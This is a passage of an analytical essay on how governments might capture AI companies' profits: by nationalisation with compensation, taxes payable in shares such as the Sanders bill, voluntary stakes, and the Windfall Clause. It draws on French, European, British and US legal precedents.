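The Council accepted bonds that the state would repay over 15 years, instead of cash, because the bonds paid a market rate of interest and the owners could sell them at once.

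The government replaced the formula with each company's best monthly average price between October 1980 and March 1981, added the 1980 dividend, and raised the total by 14% for inflation. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982) records the bill's rapporteur saying that the real cost would rise from about 30 billion francs to about 38 billion. The Council's ruling therefore raised the price by about a quarter but hardly delayed the takeover, since the final law was enacted on 11 February, less than four weeks later.

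The rapporteur's committee also proposed recovering the extra cost through a new 2% wealth tax band on fortunes above 15 million francs. The state had to pay the shareholders in full, but it could then tax the rich, many of whom would have been those shareholders.

### When full value is not required

The Council also let parliament exempt foreign-controlled banks while nationalising French-owned ones, because taking over foreign-controlled banks might cause trouble abroad.

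European human rights law has a similar gap. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights held in *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the international rule requiring compensation protects foreigners but not a state's own nationals. Nationals have a separate right to an amount "reasonably related" to the value of what they lose, but economic reform or social justice can justify paying less than the market price.

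Parliament nationalised British shipbuilders and aircraft makers in 1977. It based compensation on the companies' values during a period that had ended more than three years earlier, with no allowance for inflation since. According to a speech in Hansard (1986), three of the companies received less than the cash in their own accounts. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the terms in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), though five of the 18 judges disagreed.

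A rescued company's owners can receive nothing. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, and on that assumption the shares were worthless. English judges found the terms fair, according to Maitland Chambers' summary of *R (on the application of SRM Global Master Fund LP & Ors)* (2009).

### The American rules on taking and taxing

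The US Constitution protects owners more in one respect. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which the Supreme Court normally measures by market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the government took Anthropic at its early December price of around $2.2 trillion, it would have to pay for the future rent it wanted to capture.

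Congress has a general power to tax, and in 2013 the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that taxes are not takings. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the Court upheld a tax on yellow margarine so high that it threatened to drive the product off the market. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), it left room to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation, but judges have almost never used that exception against a federal tax. The Constitution did not prevent Congress from taxing excess profits at 95% during the Second World War.

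The main constitutional limit is that Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states according to their populations. California has about 12% of the American population, so Californians would have to pay about 12% of the tax even if most of the taxed property were there. This would be absurd for a tax on AI companies. Excises (taxes on activities) and income taxes are exempt, so the classification of a new tax matters a great deal.

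### The steel mills and the Defense Production Act

A president who wants to take over a company quickly faces a different obstacle. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike over pay. The companies kept their property and most of their managers, but had to follow the government's orders.

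In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

The ruling protects companies from a president acting alone, but not from Congress, which authorised the government's control of the railways in the First World War and could authorise a takeover again. The government would then have to compensate the companies. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made it pay a mining company for losses during a temporary wartime takeover, even though the company had kept running its own mine.

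Officials would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. It lets the president direct the supply of scarce goods and require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. It also lets the government lend to companies or promise to buy their output. The original Act let the government requisition property with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

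The Act is a poor tool for taking profits because a company that fills a priority order is entitled to its normal price, and the Act forbids price controls unless Congress separately approves them. It is more useful for gaining control, though its reach is uncertain. The rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that it does not supply Claude without usage restrictions.

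### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would take half the ownership of the larger AI companies without paying for it, and it calls this an excise tax.

The tax would apply to any company, profitable or not, with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. This covers far more than the frontier AI companies. Axios's *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* names Amazon, NVIDIA, Microsoft and SpaceX. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the separated AI company would pay.

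A company would pay in newly created shares. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the government, matching its existing mix of share classes, including any with extra votes. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would keep the same number of shares but own 5%. The company could not pay in cash, and if it handed over too few shares, the government's target stake would rise from 50% to 60%. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if it remained mostly American-run with a large American business, unless it did substantial business in its new home country.

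Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but the same rule would apply whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for its staff. If a company sold $80 billion of new shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for nothing. The government would own half of the company before and after the sale, so its stake would gain $40 billion from the sale, at the expense of the other existing owners.

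The first transfer falls on investments people have already made, but the rule for later shares is a 50% charge on raising new money, which discourages investment much more directly. A company could avoid the charge by borrowing or using its own profits, but that would be difficult for Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $900 billion and has little profit.

The shares would go into a fund under a new seven-member commission. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as its stake allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could put these goals ahead of the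 company's financial interests without risk of a lawsuit.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to Americans and on needs such as housing and health care, though Congress would still have to vote for the spending. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated the fund's size at $7 trillion, which would make 5% equal to $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person.

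It is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, which leaves mainly dividends. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $1.1 trillion, and 5% of that is $55 billion. To pay that as a dividend, Anthropic would have to pay its private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $110 billion, or about 1.6 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

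### A tax or a taking?

The bill's supporters have a respectable legal argument that it is a tax. Congress would impose it by a general rule, through the tax code, on companies engaged in a particular activity. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a similar description of a tax on doing business as a corporation. Shareholders would keep their shares, and the company would lose no cash.

The idea of having companies pay tax in shares comes from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, defends it with reservations. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he draws on the economist Dean Baker's view that corporate tax already makes the government a partner in every company. The government takes 21% of the profits and bears part of the losses through later deductions. Payment in shares would make the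 partnership explicit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities.

Avi-Yonah values government shareholdings in AI companies mainly as a way to regulate them. He doubts that the shares would raise much revenue, since AI companies rarely pay dividends and the government would lose its stake if it kept selling. He would prefer a "golden share" with special control rights, and possibly the kind of supervision that American governments developed for railways and electricity companies. He also warns that voters might blame the government for any harm caused by an AI company it partly owned.

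This emphasis on control helps the other side's case. Taxes are normally paid in money, but the bill requires voting shares and does not allow payment in money instead. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where a programme to support raisin prices required growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year. The programme was not a tax, so the case does not settle whether Congress could levy a tax payable in shares.

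Opponents could also argue that the bill is a direct tax because it taxes property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on companies' undistributed foreign profits but expressly left open whether Congress could tax wealth or rising asset values. Four of the nine justices wrote that an income tax can reach only income that someone has received. They would be very unlikely to accept a levy on the shares of a company with no profit as an income tax, so its defenders would need to persuade the Court that it was an excise.

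The closest precedent for a government taking new shares in a company is ambiguous. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government received 79.9% of the insurer AIG as a condition of an emergency loan. A large shareholder sued over the dilution. The trial judge found the deal unlawful but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then ruled that only AIG could bring such a claim. A healthy AI company could bring its own claim and point to a very large loss.

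More fundamentally, Sanders argues that the public already has a claim to AI because companies built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. If so, the transfer is like a landowner collecting a royalty. But the United States has never treated this material as government property. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

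The bill would probably face a serious risk of losing in the present Supreme Court, mainly because it takes voting power from the owners as well as value. If the Court ruled it a taking, the government would owe the owners roughly full price for the half of the industry it took.

### Half the shares or half the profits

A conventional 50% profit tax would be much safer in court. To compare the two, suppose a company makes no profit, and investors expect none for five years, followed by 118 a year for ever. If they require a return of 8% a year, the company is worth about 1,000 today. (The example ignores existing taxes and new share issues.)

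| | State takes half the shares | State taxes profits at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Shares worth 500, but no cash | Nothing |
| Years 1 to 5 | Nothing, unless it sells shares | Nothing |
| Later years, if profits are as expected | 59 a year, if the company pays out all its profits | 59 a year |
| Later years, if the company books half its profits abroad | Still 59 a year | About 30 a year |
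| If the company fails in year 3 | Nothing, unless it has already sold | Nothing |
| Votes | Half | None |

The owners lose the same amount from the profit tax as from the share transfer. If investors believe the tax will last, the company's value will halve as soon as Congress passes it, because they will then expect only 59 a year. American law would nonetheless treat the tax as routine, while the share transfer might be a taking that requires 500 in compensation.

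For the government, the biggest difference is how easily a later Congress could undo the policy. Congress could repeal the profit tax in its fourth year, before it had raised anything, much as Australia's parliament repealed its mining tax. Shares already in a public fund would be harder to give back. Shares can also raise money immediately if the state is willing to sell them. A government that wants income and can wait has little reason to choose the legally riskier route, while one that doubts its successors, or wants a say in how the company behaves, has a stronger reason. (A company could also hand over shares voluntarily, which would avoid most of the legal dispute.)

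Congress has not had to choose. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor of the bill, now numbered S. 4825. The last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

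## Whether an early offer of a share prevents a later seizure

A company could avoid the legal fight over the Sanders bill by giving the public a share before Congress demands one. It would lose some profit, but the rest might be safer. In the earlier oil example, the state taxed half the rent and seized the field once the year's rent passed 60. Suppose the owners had first given the state 5% of their shares. Shareholders receive only what is left after tax, so the state's part of the rent would rise from 50% to 52.5%. This small increase would raise the threshold for seizure from 60 to 110.

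So a small gift of shares can give the owners a lot of protection when the state is nearly indifferent between seizing the field and waiting. But if the rent later passes 110, the state seizes the field anyway, and the owners have given away the shares for nothing.

### The Windfall Clause

The *Windfall Clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract that an AI company would sign voluntarily while enormous profits were still unlikely. The company would promise to donate a rising share of its pre-tax profits once those profits reached a set fraction of world output. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates to a company that makes $2.4 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $120 trillion.

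| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion donated | Profit in this slice | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would donate about $251 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit.

The Clause costs very little at lower profits. NVIDIA would owe $1.9 billion on its current operating income of about $310 billion a year. Anthropic would owe about $0.55 billion if it earned the $175 billion a year it needs to justify its share price. A senator is already asking for half of the company, so a promise on this scale would not satisfy everyone.

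The promise is designed to cost little at signing because a company's directors have to act in its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at about 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of roughly $650 million at signing, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would judge the promise by this expected cost, much as they judge share options by their value when a company grants them. With a 20% chance of success, the same promise would cost $13 billion, so a company has less reason to sign as its prospects improve.

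O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments may be less likely to expropriate a company that has signed, because people who expected to benefit would object and other countries would resent losing their share. They concede that signing might instead mark the company as a target for nationalisation, but reply that directors would sign only if they thought a windfall unlikely, so a signature is, if anything, evidence against one. Politicians may still take a signature as a sign that the company expects a windfall.

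A bigger difficulty with the Clause as protection against a company's home state is that the money would go to the whole world. An equal split of the $251 billion among all people would give Americans about $10 billion, while the ordinary 21% corporate tax on the same profit would bring the US government about $500 billion before deductions. In the seizure example, only money that the state or its voters receive reduces the temptation to seize. The Clause should work better against a foreign host state, which might otherwise get almost nothing.

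O'Keefe and colleagues largely sympathise with the objection that governments should simply tax such profits. They do not want the Clause to replace taxation, and would let a well-designed global tax supersede it. But they argue that persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a political majority, and that taxing a company after it has become very rich could be very hard. A national tax would also mostly benefit the country that levied it. These are good reasons for a charity-minded company to sign, but its home government might be unimpressed, because its own country would benefit more from a national tax.

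### Whether companies would sign, and keep their word

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when companies would join a windfall clause. In the model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest company wins, but the less speed it gave up for safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

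A pledge makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so companies have less reason to cut corners. If they all pledge their entire windfall, they have no reason to race. In the paper's standard case, two companies each consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Under the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is 23% without a pledge and zero with a full one. Both companies gain by joining if they value a dollar given away at 58 cents or more.

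More competitors make the race more dangerous, which makes a pledge more attractive. With five companies and the other assumptions unchanged, the risk without a pledge is 45%, and companies will join if they value a donated dollar at 33 cents or more. Even that is a lot to expect of ordinary shareholders, and an investor who placed no value on donated profits would never agree to give them all away.

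Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to abandon a pledge after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want to weaken it. Their pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single Chinese laboratory could block it by refusing to sign. The model assumes that the winner pays what it pledged. It includes no government, so it cannot show whether a pledge would prevent seizure.

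OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that assumption. From 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with lower caps for later investors. Any excess was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would switch to ordinary shares with no cap. It said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors. Part of a $40 billion funding round also depended on a restructuring.

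The change took effect in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a *warrant*, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Suppose, to simplify, that the old limits had capped investors' combined returns at $1 trillion. If the company was worth $800 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap but $208 billion from a 26% stake. If the company was worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake, ignoring the warrant. The exchange therefore probably gave the non-profit more in ordinary outcomes and much less in the extraordinary ones the cap was meant for.

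OpenAI dropped its cap before it had made any profit. A Windfall Clause could be harder to escape if outsiders had the right to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributors a stake in the company and making the company pay their legal fees, but they accept that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to defeat any lawsuit.

### Intel and NVIDIA

The US government has already taken a share of two chip companies, on very different terms. On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that the chief executive of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, resign immediately. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion, which the government funded with grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government also dropped a requirement, attached to earlier grants, that Intel share any profits far above forecast.

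The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion.

Trump was soon praising the chief executive, so the deal seems to have eased the political pressure on Intel. But Intel needed money and was earning no windfall, so it is a poor test of whether a very profitable company can protect itself by offering shares. Intel also warned investors that having the US government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which supplied about three-quarters of its revenue. An AI company that gave shares to Washington might also worry its foreign customers.

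NVIDIA's arrangement involved revenue, not shares. In August 2025 it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, in return for export licences. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they passed through the United States on the way to China.

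NVIDIA was paying for permission that officials could withdraw, and agreeing to pay 15% did not stop them from asking for more on the next chip. The government also acquired a financial interest in sales it had restricted for national security reasons.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the public hold a stake in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies would give the shares voluntarily, and the returns might fund a dividend for every American household. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly recommended a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in the businesses that use their products.

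Trump took up the idea in June and said he was discussing it with AI executives, which surprised some of the leading companies (Washington Examiner, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). Senior officials had discussed how to hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, 2026).

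At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its figure on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. No other laboratory had signalled it would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

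The 5% stake OpenAI offered would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 to each American. Altman had already told Senator Sanders in June that he supported the general idea but not a 50% stake (Fortune (2026)). Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted half, and told NOTUS that the government should not accept "tip money". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics. The offer had evidently not settled how much the public should get. It may have weakened the companies' position, because they can no longer easily argue that a public stake is wrong in principle.

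No deal appears to have followed by early December, although private talks may have continued. Axios described the July conversations as very preliminary and wrote that an agreement would probably need an act of Congress. Intel's deal did not need one, because officials could use money from an existing law on chipmaking.

Anthropic, which had stayed out of the early talks, seems to have gone public in November without giving the government a stake. Its IPO filing warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

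A gift is harder to arrange now. At Anthropic's early December value of around $2.2 trillion, giving away 5% would cost its owners about $110 billion, and many of them bought their shares only weeks ago. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, so its directors might be able to defend a gift in court. Shareholders could still object that nobody had mentioned the gift before they bought.

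Anthropic has supported other ways of sharing the gains. Axios reports that the company has argued for publicly funded investment accounts, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue from model use to the government for redistribution. Based on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, that would be $510 million for that quarter, or about $2 billion a year. Payments would start at once, whether or not the company made a profit, but only if Congress passed such a levy.

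### Shares or taxes as a commitment

A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to keep it healthy. If it held 5% of Anthropic and halved the company's value by seizing the rest, it would lose $55 billion on the shares it already had. A government that taxes the company has a similar reason, since it would lose future revenue. But the loss on shares would appear immediately in the market price, and an official who expects to leave office soon might care more about that than about future revenue.

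The stake also makes a full takeover slightly cheaper. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, which the government could take for $200 million. If the company had already given it five million shares, the rest would cost $190 million. The saving is small at 5% but large at 50%. Chile, mentioned earlier, already owned 51% of its main copper mines when it seized the rest.

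The R Street Institute worries that a shareholder government would favour its own companies over new rivals. Taxes create the same incentive, though a weaker one. Suppose a company earns 100 before tax, and a new rival would lower prices for customers, cutting the company's profit to 40 while earning 30 itself. At a 21% tax rate, the government would lose 6.3 in revenue, because total profits would fall from 100 to 70. It would also lose 2.4 in after-tax profit if it owned 5% of the first company, or 23.7 if it owned half. A tax-collecting government therefore already has some interest in protecting high profits, and a small stake adds little to it, while a large stake in one company adds a great deal.

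Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce favouritism among the companies that joined. It would not help newcomers or the developers of free models, who could lower the fund's value without contributing to it.

A government that holds shares could also lose money by enforcing safety rules. If a delayed release lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $11 billion. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Bessent and Lutnick, who had discussed what to do with the shares, also took part in the talks before the release of one of those models, GPT-5.6 (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

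Like R Street, David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, fears that public ownership would let officials influence the output of AI models (Fortune, 2026). Non-voting shares would reduce that risk, but the government would still have an interest in a high share price.

Amodei's levy would avoid most of these conflicts, because the government would collect it from every company, including new ones, and would get no shareholder votes. But it is a weaker commitment, because Congress could raise a 3% levy to 10% by an ordinary vote, whereas taking more shares by force would probably lead to a constitutional lawsuit. Still, a company that gives 5% of its shares gets no protection from higher taxes on the other 95%.

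Earlier bargains of this kind mostly delayed larger government claims. Venezuela's equal division of oil profits lasted about ten years before the government raised its share, and another 17 or so passed before it nationalised the industry. That delay was valuable to the oil companies. Even a few years' delay could be worth the share a frontier AI company gave up, because most of its present assets would be obsolete in far less time than Venezuela took to nationalise.

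A fixed 5% gift would protect the owners less as profits grew. In the oil example, it protects them only until the rent passes 110. If they gave 20% of their shares instead, the state would receive 60% of the rent, as much as it could earn by running the field itself, so it would never gain by seizing the field. The owners would not have to give up all 20% at once, because they could promise additional shares at set levels of profit, somewhat like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant. The state's share would then rise as seizure became more tempting.

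How much the owners must give up to prevent a seizure depends on how badly the state would run the company. The 20% figure assumes that 40% of the rent would disappear under state management. If AI could do most of the research and only 10% would disappear, the owners would have to give up 80% of their shares to completely remove the state's temptation to seize the company. In that case, the government's constitutional duty to pay for what it takes would protect them much better than any gift they would be willing to make.
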